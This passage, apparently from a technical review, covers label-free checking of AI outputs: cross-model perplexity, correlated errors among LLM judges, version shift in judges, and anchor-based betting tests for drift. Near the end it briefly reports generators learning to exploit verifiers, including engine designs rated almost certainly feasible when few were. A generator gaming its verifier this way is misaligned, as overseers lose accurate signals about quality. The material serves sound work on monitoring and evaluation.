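*Algebraic Evaluation Theorems* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2024) makes a stronger assumption, similar to Weaver's, that the models' errors are independent. This makes it possible to solve for the models' accuracies exactly, leaving two possible solutions. The calculation sometimes gives an impossible result, such as an accuracy that is a complex number, which proves that the errors weren't independent, but they may be dependent even when the result is plausible.

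### Cross-model perplexity and entropy

A generator's own uncertainty can help identify wrong answers, but not when the generator is confidently wrong. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) instead measures how probable the answer is according to a second model. This model processes the question and the generator's answer all at once, in a single forward pass, without generating any text. For each token of the answer (a word or part of a word), it calculates the probability that this token would come next.

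Cross-model perplexity combines these probabilities into one number. If the answer has T tokens and the second model gives token t a probability of pₜ, then

cross-model perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × Σ log pₜ).

For a one-token answer, perplexity is one divided by the token's probability. A probability of 0.5 gives a perplexity of 2, and a probability of 0.01 gives 100. High perplexity suggests that the answer is wrong.

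Cross-model entropy measures how uncertain the second model is at each position, regardless of which token the generator wrote there. The entropy at one position is −Σ p log p, summed over every possible next token, and the final figure is the average over the answer. Suppose the generator answers "A" to a multiple-choice question, and the second model assigns 98% probability to "B" and 2% to "A". The perplexity is 50, but the entropy is only about 0.1 because the second model is nearly certain. If it assigns 50% to each, the perplexity drops to 2 and the entropy rises to 0.69.

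Gorbett and Jana tested both measures with seven small models, from 270 million to 8 billion parameters, in 14 or 15 pairs per benchmark. The table shows the average AUC for ranking wrong answers above correct ones.

| Benchmark | Generator's own entropy | Cross-model perplexity | Cross-model entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| TriviaQA with a passage to read | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
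| TriviaQA without a passage | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

Cross-model perplexity worked best on MMLU, where it beat all the other measures in 12 of 15 model pairs. But an MMLU answer is a single letter, so having the second model answer the question and comparing the letters takes little more compute. For pairs in which the second model was over 5 points more accurate than the first, this comparison had an average AUC of 0.76, against 0.75 for perplexity.

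A single forward pass saves much more computation when answers are long, but both measures were weak on GSM8K, the only test with long answers. Having the second model solve each GSM8K problem and comparing the final answers gave an AUC of 0.90. Gorbett and Jana suggest that token probabilities are poorly suited to finding mistakes in written reasoning. A solution with one wrong number may consist mostly of tokens to which the second model also assigns high probability.

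On TriviaQA with a passage, the generator's own entropy beat cross-model perplexity in 9 of 14 pairs, including all six pairs of similar-sized models from different families. When Qwen2.5 7B scored Mistral 7B's answers, perplexity had an AUC of 0.42, worse than guessing, while Mistral's own entropy had an AUC of 0.85. The two models were almost equally accurate, and Gorbett and Jana think they may have had the same gaps in knowledge. Perplexity can also be high because the generator worded a correct answer unusually.

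Neither measure needs labels, but an operator needs some labels to find out which measure works on a given task. Perplexity was a good choice for MMLU and a bad one for Mistral's answers on TriviaQA, and an operator could not have known this without labels.

A more capable second model didn't reliably help. On MMLU, the rank correlation between the models' accuracy gap and the AUC of cross-model perplexity was only 0.12. Gorbett and Jana conclude that differences in training matter more on this kind of task. Their correlation leaves out two pairs with nearly equal accuracy, both with an AUC of about 0.58. Including them raises it to about 0.32, which could still easily be due to chance with 15 pairs. On TriviaQA the correlation was 0.63, so a more knowledgeable second model seemed to help. The second model was at least as accurate as the generator in every pair, so the study doesn't show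 whether a weaker model could check a stronger one this way.

### The arithmetic of shared errors

Comparing two models can't reveal an error that both make on the same item. In one of Gorbett and Jana's model pairs on MMLU, perplexity was far higher when only the generator was wrong than when both models were wrong.

The share of errors that stay hidden depends on how strongly the models' errors are correlated. Suppose two verifiers each give the wrong verdict on 10% of outputs. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, of outputs. More generally, if each has an error rate of e and their errors have a correlation of ρ, then

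share both get wrong = e² + ρ × e × (1 − e).

If two verifiers are each wrong on 10% of outputs and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both are wrong on 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%, of outputs. Each is wrong alone on another 4.5%, so they disagree on 9%.

| Correlation between errors | Verifiers disagree | Both wrong | Share wrong when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | 1% | 1.2% |
| 0.25 | 13.5% | 3.25% | 3.8% |
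| 0.5 | 9% | 5.5% | 6.0% |
| 1 | 0% | 10% | 10% |

Each verifier has the same accuracy in every row, but the two disagree less when their errors are more alike. An operator who sees 9% disagreement and assumes independent errors would calculate that each verifier is wrong on 4.7% of outputs, less than half the true rate. Replacing one verifier with a model more like the other would also reduce disagreement without improving accuracy.

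### How strongly models' errors are correlated

Two accurate models will often be right on the same items simply because both are usually right, so researchers have to allow for this when they measure similarity. A standard measure, error consistency, compares how often two models are both right or both wrong with how often this would happen if their errors were independent:

error consistency = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected).

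In the example with a correlation of 0.5, the verifiers are both right or both wrong on 91% of outputs, compared with 82% if their errors were independent. The error consistency is therefore 0.09 / 0.18, or 0.5.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues refined this measure for multiple-choice questions in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). Their version, CAPA, counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability that each model gives to every option. They found that leading models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. If this trend continues, comparing the best available models will reveal a smaller share of their errors.

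Judges also tend to give higher marks to models that are similar to them. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark 39 models' answers to MMLU-Pro questions as right or wrong, without an answer key. The correlation between a model's similarity to the judge and the marks it received averaged 0.84. Part of this correlation is deserved, because accurate models tend to resemble accurate judges. After controlling for the graded model's accuracy, the correlation ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across judges. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct but only 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although the Llama model was 10 points more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions. Excluding a judge from its own ranking therefore doesn't remove all favouritism.

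*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. This happened more often with accurate models and with models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. The paper notes that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, which may lead accurate models to choose the same one. Models with little training in common could therefore still make the same errors, which would be just as hard to detect by comparing the models.

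Some pairs of models share many more errors than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) had models answer GPQA Diamond questions several times and compared the answers in pairs. Among pairings with at least one wrong answer, the share in which both models gave the same wrong answer ranged from 2% to 47% across four pairs of models. An operator with even a modest set of labelled items can therefore gain a lot by measuring this overlap before choosing a second verifier. Picking a model from another family is a reasonable start, and Lu and colleagues' results on cross-family checking support it, but it doesn't guarantee a low overlap.

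Models' errors can also be highly correlated in tasks without fixed answer options. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast 568 events, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. The paper compares this with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research. Some correlation is unavoidable in forecasting, because when an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction. The result is therefore weaker evidence about verifiers than studies of pass/fail verdicts.

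### Why larger panels add little

Correlated errors limit how much an operator gains by adding judges to a panel. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, averaging their votes reduces random error only as much as averaging the votes of a smaller number of independent judges:

effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

However many judges there are, this number can't exceed 1/ρ. Three studies from 2026 used this measure.

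| Study | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* (2026) | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) | 10 | about 0.2 | 3.5 |

In the nine-judge study, all the judges were wrong on 51 items (5.1% of the total). If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item. In about half of these shared mistakes, the judges reported a contradiction where the reference labels had none. The judges evidently shared a bias, and adding more judges with the same bias would not correct it.

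*SynthAVE*, which labels products for online shops, used 21 judges, each with a different combination of model and prompt. Their errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so adding a new prompt for the same model helped less than adding a model from a new family. The panel still did better than any single judge, but with an average correlation of 0.36, even an unlimited number of similar judges would be equivalent to only 2.8 independent ones.

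The same limit applies to unanimous votes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* calculates that even when all ten of its judges agree, they provide as much independent evidence as 3.5 judges. An evaluator who has ten judges vote on 100 pairs of responses and treats the votes as 1,000 independent observations would get a confidence interval about 40% too narrow.

The arithmetic also applies to an ensemble of reward models whose scores are averaged. If their errors have a correlation of 0.4, averaging five models leaves 52% of a single model's error variance, and averaging a hundred still leaves 41%. An ensemble therefore reduces the errors the models make separately but keeps the ones they share. If all the models overrate long answers, for example, training can push their scores up together, and their disagreement will give no warning.

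### When the reference label is wrong

When a model disagrees with a reference label, the label may be wrong, even though the disagreement usually counts as the model's mistake. In *When Repair Accuracy Misleads*, Qi and Wang (2026) generated yes/no questions about photographs from existing annotations and collected the ones that Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that answers questions about images, seemed to get wrong. One author examined 100 of these apparent failures and found 45 clear model errors, 37 wrong labels and 18 ambiguous cases. Given the sample size, the true share of wrong labels among the apparent failures could be anywhere from 28% to 47%.

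Wrong labels are much more common among apparent failures than in the whole dataset, because a correct answer counts as a failure whenever its label is wrong. Suppose 30 of 1,000 labels are wrong and a model answers 90% of questions correctly. It gets 97 of the 970 correctly labelled questions wrong, and its correct answers to 27 of the other 30 also count as failures. Wrong labels then account for 27 of 124 apparent failures, or 22%, although only 3% of all labels are wrong. If the model improves to 98%, they account for about 60%, so when a more accurate model disagrees with a label, the label is more likely to be wrong.

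Qi and Wang used a panel to filter out bad labels. Three models from different developers answered each question from the image, without seeing the label, and a failure stayed in the dataset only if the majority agreed with the label. The panel removed 36 of the 37 wrong labels in the examined sample, but also 15 of the 45 real model errors. These results may somewhat overstate how well the panel works, because Qi and Wang calibrated it on the same 100 cases.

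The filter made a large difference to training. On separate questions labelled by a person, the original model was right on 87.4% of pairs. Training on the unfiltered failures lowered this to 80.8%, while training on the filtered ones raised it to 92.4%.

Sometimes there may be no correct label. Human experts agree on only about 80% of MT-Bench comparisons. If each comparison has a correct verdict, two experts who disagree on 20% of them can't both be more than 90% accurate. Corrada-Emmanuel suggests that researchers who build an answer key from experts' votes should report what the disagreements imply about the experts' accuracy. He also points out that the logical alarm can treat the answer key as one more grader. If the alarm sounds only when the key is included, either the key or the judges could be at fault.

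### Acting on disagreement

When two verifiers disagree about an output, the operator has reason to hold it back and send it to a person, or to a stronger judge under an escalation rule. Rejecting every output that either verifier rejects avoids this extra review but also rejects more good outputs. With two independent verifiers like the one in the running example, this rule would cut the false acceptance rate from 20% to 4% but raise the false rejection rate from 10% to 19%.

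If two verifiers disagree too often, they can't both meet the operator's accuracy standard, and at least one needs replacing or retraining. For a standard of 95% accuracy, this happens when they disagree on more than 10% of outputs. To find out which verifier is better, the operator only needs to label the outputs on which they disagree. If verifier A is right on 25 of 30 disagreements and B on the other 5, B makes 20 more mistakes than A overall, because they make the same number of mistakes on the outputs where they agree. These labels don't show how accurate either verifier is, since they could both be wrong on many of the outputs where they agree.

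Human checks are still needed when verifiers agree, because finding out how many errors they share requires labeling a random sample of the outputs on which they agree. If each verifier is wrong on 10% of outputs, a sample of 200 would contain about 2 wrong verdicts if their errors are independent and about 12 if the correlation is 0.5. A sample of this size can reveal a serious overlap.

A rise or fall in the disagreement rate between two verifiers is a reason to label new outputs. A rise could come from harder tasks, a different generator or a change in either verifier. A fall could mean the verifiers have become more accurate, or only that their mistakes have become more alike.

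When several verifiers reject a reference label, a person should judge the item without seeing the label or the verifiers' verdicts. The verifiers shouldn't overwrite the label. In Qi and Wang's sample, the panel rejected 65 apparent failures, and only 36 of them had wrong labels.

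## Telling a worse generator from a changed verifier

If a verifier's average score drops, either the generator has got worse or the verifier has become stricter. To test ways of telling these apart, researchers introduce a known change into a stream of scored outputs, such as switching to a new verifier partway through. They then check whether a method detects the change and attributes it to the right cause.

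### How much verdicts vary when nothing changes

An operator first needs to know how much scores vary when neither the generator nor the verifier has changed. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, had four LLM judges make the same comparisons ten times each, with the model version fixed and the temperature at 0. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 user prompts. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 4.9%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed between 5% and 10%. Gemini's verdicts flipped about 40% of the time on items where they varied at all, which implies that they varied on roughly one item in eight. Ayyagari suspects that the variation comes from how cloud hardware processes many requests together, but did not test this.

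Other judges differ just as much in how consistently they repeat their scores. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) had three judges rescore 15 items from a Thai bar exam three times at temperature 0. On a scale where 1 is perfect, self-agreement was 0.998 for Claude 4.6 Opus, 0.945 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.877 for GPT-5.4 Pro. Higher temperatures add more noise. Earlier studies cited in *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found that judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70% at temperature 1.

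Random changes like these mostly cancel out in an average. If a verifier is inconsistent on 120 of 1,000 outputs, passing each either 30% or 70% of the time, its overall pass rate varies by about half a percentage point between runs. Drawing a different 1,000 outputs each week adds more variation, about 1.2 points for a verifier that passes 83%. In Ayyagari's tests, Gemini ranked the same models in its top groups in all ten runs, but the noisier Sonnet judges reshuffled their top three or top five in about half of the comparisons between runs.

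Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues (2026) make a much stronger claim about noise in *SIFT*. They attribute over 80% of the instability in verdicts to random variation rather than to a shift in what the verifier scores. They studied detectors that judge whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. They altered the reasoning in ways that should not affect the verdict, such as paraphrasing or translating it, and counted how often the verdict changed. To estimate the random part, they trained each detector four times with different random seeds and measured how often the copies disagreed.

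Their results support the 80% figure for only one of the six detectors. That detector's verdict changed in 28.2% of cases, and random variation accounted for 23.2 of those points. For the other five, random variation accounted for 27% to 30% of the changes, so most of the instability came from the altered text. The experiment also compared retrained copies of a detector, not repeated scores from a single copy, so it is better evidence about retraining, where some verdicts will change even if the training data stay the same.

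### What a new version does to scores

Replacing a verifier can move scores far more than this noise does. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 LLM judges mark 977 practice essays for a Brazilian school exam on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The judges included five pairs of older and newer versions, and the average marks within each pair differed by 19 to 133 points. The largest difference was a 133-point drop from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, so a school that made that switch would see its average mark fall by that much even if its students' writing hadn't changed.

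Correlation with human marks, the usual measure of a judge's quality, would not have revealed this drop. The two Sonnet versions had almost the same correlation, 0.51 and 0.53, because correlation ignores a shift that affects all essays equally. Averaging repeated marks doesn't help either, because it reduces random variation but leaves a judge that is 100 points too harsh just as harsh.

Scoring the same anchor essays with both versions reveals the shift. With 20 essays, Sunkavalli detected four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time. The difference between the two versions' scores on an essay had a standard deviation of 47 to 104 points, so the average difference over 20 essays has a standard error of 11 to 23 points. That is small enough to detect a shift of 133 points but not one of 19, which took about 100 essays to detect reliably.

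The comparison requires the old version's scores, but a provider can withdraw a model at any time, as one did in the middle of Sunkavalli's study. Operators should have each verifier score the anchors while it is still available, and save the results.

The average shift can also hide a more serious change. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) compared older and newer versions of three open models as judges of research proposals. They used 48 anchor proposals, including some clearly sound and some clearly flawed, and a pool of up to 300 others. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about 0.3 standard deviations on both sets, and adjusting scores by a constant can remove most of such a shift from the average.

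Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on the weakest third of the pool by 0.80 standard deviations and more lenient on the strongest third by 0.43. These differences nearly cancelled out on average, but no constant correction could remove them because they went in opposite directions.

Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals in the pool the same score. It still wrote specific comments on each proposal and could still list their defects, but its scores had become almost useless for telling proposals apart. An operator who looked only at the average score would have seen it rise by 0.45 standard deviations and might have tried to correct for this by subtracting the increase from each score.

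Zhang and Yang also had each version score the pool twice, to tell a real reordering from noise. When Qwen 3.6 replaced Qwen 3.5, 37% of the proposals in the top 30% changed, but that was only 12 percentage points more than changed between two runs of the same version. For Gemma, 39% changed, which was 35 points more than between runs.

They turned these findings into a check that takes about 200 judge calls on anchors:

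- If more than half the scores are identical, or the judge barely separates good anchors from flawed ones, don't use the new version.
- If the ranking changes more than it does between two runs of the same version, keep the old version or rescore earlier outputs with the new one.
- If only the general level has moved, and more than 10% of verdicts change at the acceptance threshold, calibrate the new scores on the anchors.

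They chose these thresholds after seeing some of their data, then applied them unchanged to two other pairs of judges. The change from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 met the check's criteria for calibration. On a larger pool, calibration reduced the share of changed verdicts from 33% to 19%.

Anchors were better for detecting that a judge had changed than for measuring by how much. Gemma's shift was 0.30 standard deviations on the anchors but 0.11 on the pool, where the true shift could have been zero. GPT-5.5's shift was 0.45 on the anchors and 0.73 on the pool. An anchor set with many clearly good and clearly bad examples differs from ordinary outputs, so a judge's shift may be larger or smaller on the anchors.

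### A betting test on anchor scores

An operator can check a new version before installing it only if they know it is coming, and a provider can change a hosted judge without notice. To catch such changes, *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes monitoring the judge and the generator at the same time.

In this system, a cheap judge scores every output and a strong judge scores a random sample, 30% in the main tests. The main monitor combines the two kinds of score through prediction-powered inference and tests for a fall in quality separately for each combination of topic and aspect of quality, such as the helpfulness of creative writing. When Li pooled all topics, the monitor never detected a mild decline in one topic.

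The main monitor treats the strong judge's scores as correct, so a stricter judge can look like a worse generator. To tell the two apart, Li adds a fixed set of anchors with human labels that never change. After every fifth output, for example, the system picks an anchor at random, has the current strong judge score it, and compares the score with the human label. A worse generator cannot affect this gap because the anchors and labels are fixed. If the gap changes by more than noise would produce, the judge has changed.

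To decide how much movement is too much, the system places bets. Before monitoring starts, it calculates the judge's average gap from the human labels and converts it to a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means no difference. It then starts with an imaginary fund of $1 and bets that the judge has become stricter. The stake for each bet depends only on earlier anchor scores. After each new score,

new fund = old fund × (1 + stake × (baseline gap − new gap)).

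If the baseline gap is 0.50 and the stake is 1, a new gap of 0.40 increases the fund by 10% and a new gap of 0.60 reduces it by 10%. A second fund is used in the same way to bet that the judge has become more lenient.

If the judge hasn't changed, gains and losses balance on average, as in a fair casino. A gambler who starts there with $1 and cannot borrow has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching $100. If the chance were higher, the gambler could stop at $100 and profit on average, which is impossible in a fair game. This limit holds however long the game lasts and however often anyone checks the fund, so the operator can check it after every anchor score.

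An ordinary statistical test has no such protection. A test with a 5% false alarm rate has that rate for a single run, and each repeat adds another chance of a false alarm.

One of Li's datasets has five qualities, with two funds for each. The alarm sounds when any of the ten funds reaches $100. Each fund has at most a 1% chance of reaching $100 by luck, so the overall chance of a false alarm is at most 10%.

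If the judge has changed, the winning fund grows by compounding. If it grows by 10% per anchor score, it passes $100 after 49 scores. That takes 245 outputs if the system scores an anchor after every fifth output, or 980 if it scores one after every twentieth.

The system returns one of three verdicts:

- "None" means that neither the main monitor nor the anchor test has sounded an alarm.
- "Judge" means that the anchor test has sounded an alarm, either before the main monitor or within a set number of outputs after it.
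- "System" means that the main monitor has sounded an alarm and the anchor test did not follow within that window.

The window is necessary because a stricter judge also lowers the scores of new outputs, so the main monitor may react first. If the generator and the judge both change, the verdict is "judge", since the scores are unreliable until someone recalibrates the judge. An operator who gets this verdict still has to find out whether the generator has gotten worse.

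### How often the test names the right cause

Li built test streams from two datasets with human ratings, HelpSteer2 (assistant replies) and TL;DR (summaries). Each stream had 1,200 outputs, with a change planted at position 300, and Li ran each test with 60 random seeds. The strong judge was Gemini 3.1 Pro. To simulate a worse generator, Li filled one topic with outputs that the strong judge rated low but the cheap judge rated high. To simulate a stricter judge, Li lowered the strong judge's scores by 0.25 on a 0-to-1 scale and added noise.

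The table shows the number of runs with each verdict, using a window of 50 outputs.

| What changed | Anchors | HelpSteer2: none / system / judge | TL;DR: none / system / judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 200, every 5th output | 58 / 0 / 2 | 58 / 0 / 2 |
| Generator got worse | 200, every 5th output | 17 / 41 / 2 | 2 / 56 / 2 |
| Judge got stricter | 200, every 5th output | 0 / 0 / 60 | 0 / 5 / 55 |
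| Judge got stricter | 50, every 20th output | 0 / 48 / 12 | 0 / 58 / 2 |

With too few anchor scores, the system detected the change caused by the stricter judge but usually attributed it to the generator, in 48 of 60 runs on one dataset and 58 of 60 on the other. An engineer who trusted those verdicts would have tried to fix a product that wasn't broken. The main monitor raised its alarm hundreds of outputs before the anchor test did. Scoring more outputs with the strong judge makes this mistake more likely, so a team that strengthens its main monitor this way also needs to score anchors more often.

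Waiting longer before blaming the generator also helps. Li tested this by giving the same judge a prompt with stricter marking instructions. With a window of 50 outputs, the system wrongly blamed the generator in 10 of 60 runs on HelpSteer2 and 3 of 60 on TL;DR. With a window of 300, those counts fell to 3 and 0. The longer window did not reduce detection of real declines in the generator, but it does delay the "system" verdict.

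Li also replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which raised most average scores slightly, by at most 0.072. With 200 anchors and a score after every fifth output, the system detected the replacement in 60 of 60 runs on HelpSteer2 and 50 of 60 on TL;DR, typically about 500 to 550 outputs after the change. Li reports 97% for HelpSteer2 in a separate comparison and doesn't explain the difference. With 50 anchors and a score after every twentieth output, the system detected the replacement in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset.

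The system never attributed the effect of this version change to the generator, but that is partly because its main monitor detects only falling scores. A more lenient judge raises scores, so it can't trigger that monitor, and it can also hide a real decline in the generator. The tests with stricter judges are therefore better evidence that the system can distinguish a worse generator from a changed judge.

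A rolling z-test, repeated at the 5% level after every anchor score, gave false alarms in 75% of runs on HelpSteer2 and 67% on TL;DR when the judge had not changed. Li describes this as standard industry practice but cites no evidence of how common it is. Page–Hinkley, an older method, with its threshold tuned on separate unchanged streams, gave false alarms in 8% and 3% of runs. But it detected the switch to Gemini 3.5 Flash in only 8% of runs on HelpSteer2 and 40% on TL;DR.

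Li's main configuration costs about 64% as much as having the strong judge score every output. The cheap judge accounts for 12.5 percentage points of this, the strong judge's sample for 30 and the anchors for about 20. A cheaper version, at 21%, misses most declines in the generator's quality.

These results come from a single-author preprint. The 60 runs repeatedly sample the same two datasets and test only one model replacement, one stricter prompt and one artificial shift, and all the judges are Gemini models. The tests support the design of the system, especially the need for frequent anchor scores, but the detection rates could be quite different for another judge.

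The simulation also leaves out an error that a live system would have. Li's baseline is exact because it uses saved anchor scores from the unchanged judge. A live judge's scores would vary slightly between runs, so a single pass over the anchors would give a slightly wrong baseline. If repeated scores vary by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, one pass over 200 anchors gives a typical error of about 0.007, and ten passes reduce it to about 0.002. Even an error this small can eventually trigger a false alarm about the judge if the test runs indefinitely. Scoring the anchors several times before launch makes this less likely.

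### What a fixed anchor set misses

A fixed anchor set shows whether the verifier still scores old outputs the same way. A verifier can pass this test and still be wrong about today's outputs. The table applies Li's rule to several kinds of change, assuming each is large enough to set off any alarm it affects.

| What changes | Scores on new outputs | Anchor scores | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The generator gets worse | Fall | Unchanged | System |
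| The verifier gets stricter | Fall | Fall | Judge |
| New outputs are good, but the verifier underrates them | Fall | Unchanged | System (wrong) |
| New outputs have faults the verifier can't see | Unchanged or rise | Unchanged | None (wrong) |
| The standard of quality rises | Unchanged | Unchanged | None (wrong) |

When the bank moves from mortgage letters to car loan letters, its anchors are still all about mortgages. If the verifier marks good car loan letters too low, the main monitor sounds an alarm but the anchor monitor doesn't, so the bank would wrongly conclude that its generator had got worse. If the verifier instead misses the typical mistakes in car loan letters, neither alarm sounds. The same thing happens when training teaches a generator to exploit a verifier's weaknesses, because the anchor set contains none of the new outputs.

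Anchors also can't show that the standard has changed, because their labels record the old one. In the earlier tax example, a verifier that keeps accepting the old allowance still matches the frozen labels. Once someone corrects the verifier, it no longer matches them, so the anchor test may flag it as faulty. Li acknowledges that anchor labels can become outdated and recommends relabelling them periodically.

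Li's anchor test may also miss a change that affects only one topic. It combines all topics to reduce the number of judge calls, so if the judge became stricter only about code, for example, the overall gap might change too little to notice.

Someone has to label a random sample of current outputs to find failures on new kinds of output, and has to apply the current standard to find out whether it has moved. Suppose the verifier's false acceptance rate on new outputs has risen from 20% to 50%. If one in ten outputs is bad, a random sample of 200 contains about 20 bad ones, and the verifier would pass about 10 of them instead of 4. An operator who treats eight or more as a warning would catch the rise about 87% of the time, with a 3% chance of a false alarm if nothing had changed. But repeating this check every week would give about an 80% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, so a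 betting test is useful for fresh labels too.

### Revising a judge's prompt as inputs change

When an LLM judge no longer matches fresh human labels, the operator can use those labels to rewrite the judge's prompt. *PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that does this repeatedly. It collects human scores on recent cases, detects when the prompt needs revising, and uses another model or a search program to produce a new one. Some methods rewrite the scoring rubric, and others add rules or worked examples.

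The test data were German and English conversations between customers and online shops' chatbots, which people had rated from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalization. Each stream had 500 turns, and the mix of human scores changed abruptly after turn 214. The judge model stayed the same throughout. The system revised the judge's prompt on a fixed schedule, with one revision at turn 163 and the next at turn 265, so the judge scored about 50 turns after the change with the old prompt.

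Kleinkop and colleagues tried six revision methods with each of two judges, GPT-5.4 nano and Gemma 4 26B. For all 12 combinations, the advantage over the original prompt shrank after the shift. By the end, all 12 were clearly ahead again, but most by less than before the shift. The table gives three examples from one type of stream. Each figure is the reduction in the judge's error compared with the original prompt, so a negative figure means the error was higher.

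| Judge and revision method | Before the shift | Just after | After the next revision | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano, new rubrics | 58.0% | −12.1% | 10.8% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5.4 nano, evolved prompt with selected examples | 50.6% | 20.5% | 25.9% | 27.0% |
| Gemma 4, added rules and examples | 58.7% | 31.3% | 45.8% | 51.0% |

The original prompt didn't get worse at the shift in these streams. The published medians imply that its error with GPT-5.4 nano fell from over 0.8 points to about 0.6, while the error with the new rubrics rose from 0.37 to 0.66. The earlier revisions had probably fitted the judge too closely to the first set of conversations, so part of the later recovery made up for harm those revisions had caused. Kleinkop and colleagues also suspect this but did not test it.

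Revising soon after errors appear reduced the harm. In a smaller test with GPT-5.4 nano, the system revised the prompt whenever the average error over the latest 20 human scores reached 0.4 points. Average error over the whole stream was 0.47 with new rubrics, compared with 0.53 on the fixed schedule, and 0.49 with the evolved prompt alone, compared with 0.59. Waiting for 50 scores and an error of 0.6 was less effective, and with new rubrics it was slightly worse than the fixed schedule. The faster trigger also causes more revisions, which cost money.

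The best method depended on the judge. In an earlier comparison without a planted shift, only 2 of 23 configurations balanced error and token use efficiently for both judges, and both rewrote the rubric. The most accurate configuration for Gemma used about 18.7 million tokens on a 500-turn stream, roughly 37,000 per turn. A larger version of the same method used 26.3 million and was no more accurate. Each configuration ran only three times in this comparison, so small differences between methods may be due to chance.

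The main obstacle to using these results is getting enough human labels. The system received a human score for every turn immediately, and a team with those scores would have little need for a judge. Kleinkop and colleagues note that real feedback is often late, sparse or disputed. If people scored only one turn in 50, the faster trigger would need 1,000 turns to collect its 20 scores, which is twice the length of the test stream.

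## Why checking and retraining a verifier on fresh outputs can mislead

A natural way to keep a verifier up to date is to test it on the generator's latest outputs and retrain it on them when its accuracy falls. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) shows that this can ruin a good verifier when the verifier checks only one of several conditions for success, but the test measures how well it predicts overall success.

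### How a better generator lowers a good verifier's score

Suppose an answer to a maths problem succeeds only if it is in the required format and gives the right number, but a verifier checks only the format. To test the verifier, someone labels fresh answers as overall successes or failures and computes the AUC of its scores.

Some failures are in the wrong format, and the others satisfy F but give the wrong number. Let q be the share of failures that satisfy F. The own-failure AUC is the chance that the verifier scores a success above a failure in the wrong format, and the cross AUC is the chance that it scores a success above a failure in the right format. A random failure is in the wrong format with probability 1 − q, so

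AUC = (1 − q) × own-failure AUC + q × cross AUC.

A perfect format checker has an own-failure AUC of 1. It gives every correctly formatted answer the same score, whether or not the number is right, and the AUC counts a tie as one half. Its cross AUC is therefore 0.5, and its overall AUC is

(1 − q) + q/2 = 1 − q/2.

Suppose 500 of 1,000 answers fail at first, 400 of them because of the format. Then q, the share of failures with other causes, is 0.2, and a checker that judges format perfectly has an AUC of 0.90. After the generator learns the format, only 100 answers fail, 3 of them because of the format. Now q is 0.97 and the AUC is 0.515, close to guessing, even though the checker still judges format perfectly.

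Cieślak and Łubiński found this pattern in two tasks. In the first, a small Qwen2.5 model designed 3D-printed rocket engines. Condition F required the design to be printable and fit the available space, and M required its mass to be close to a target. The second task used GSM8K problems, where F required the final answer to be in a box and M required it to be correct. In both tasks, they trained the generator to prefer outputs that scored well, then compared a learned verifier for F with an exact check.

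| | Engines, before training | Engines, after | GSM8K, before training | GSM8K, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs that succeed overall | 2.6% | 13.4% | 30.2% | 64.7% |
| Outputs that satisfy F | 26% | 87% | 42% | 98% |
| Share of failures that satisfy F (q) | 0.33 | 0.97 | 0.16 | 0.96 |
| Learned verifier, overall AUC | 0.802 | 0.532 | 0.919 | 0.506 |
| Learned verifier, own-failure AUC | 0.951 | 0.966 | 0.997 | 0.995 |
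| Exact check, overall AUC | 0.833 | 0.515 | 0.922 | 0.519 |

The learned verifiers detected failures of F about as well after training as before, yet their overall AUC fell almost to 0.5. The AUC of the exact checks fell just as far, so the drop came from the generator improving.

Testing the verifier against labels for F avoids this problem. The engine verifier's condition requires that a design can be printed and that it fits, and training changed the mix of those failures too. Designs that could be printed but did not fit made up 5% to 8% of infeasible designs before training and as much as 93% afterwards. The verifier had learned to judge both requirements, so its AUC against feasibility labels stayed between 0.94 and 0.99.

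A falling AUC can also mean that the verifier is failing. In another engine experiment, a generator learned to exploit the verifier, which rated the generator's designs 99.99% likely to be feasible when only 1.8% were. The overall AUC alone isn't enough to distinguish this from a harmless change in the mix of failures.

### When the overall AUC is uninformative or favours a worse verifier

An operator who knows q can sometimes still learn something from the overall AUC. The cross AUC must lie between 0 and 1, so the own-failure AUC must lie between

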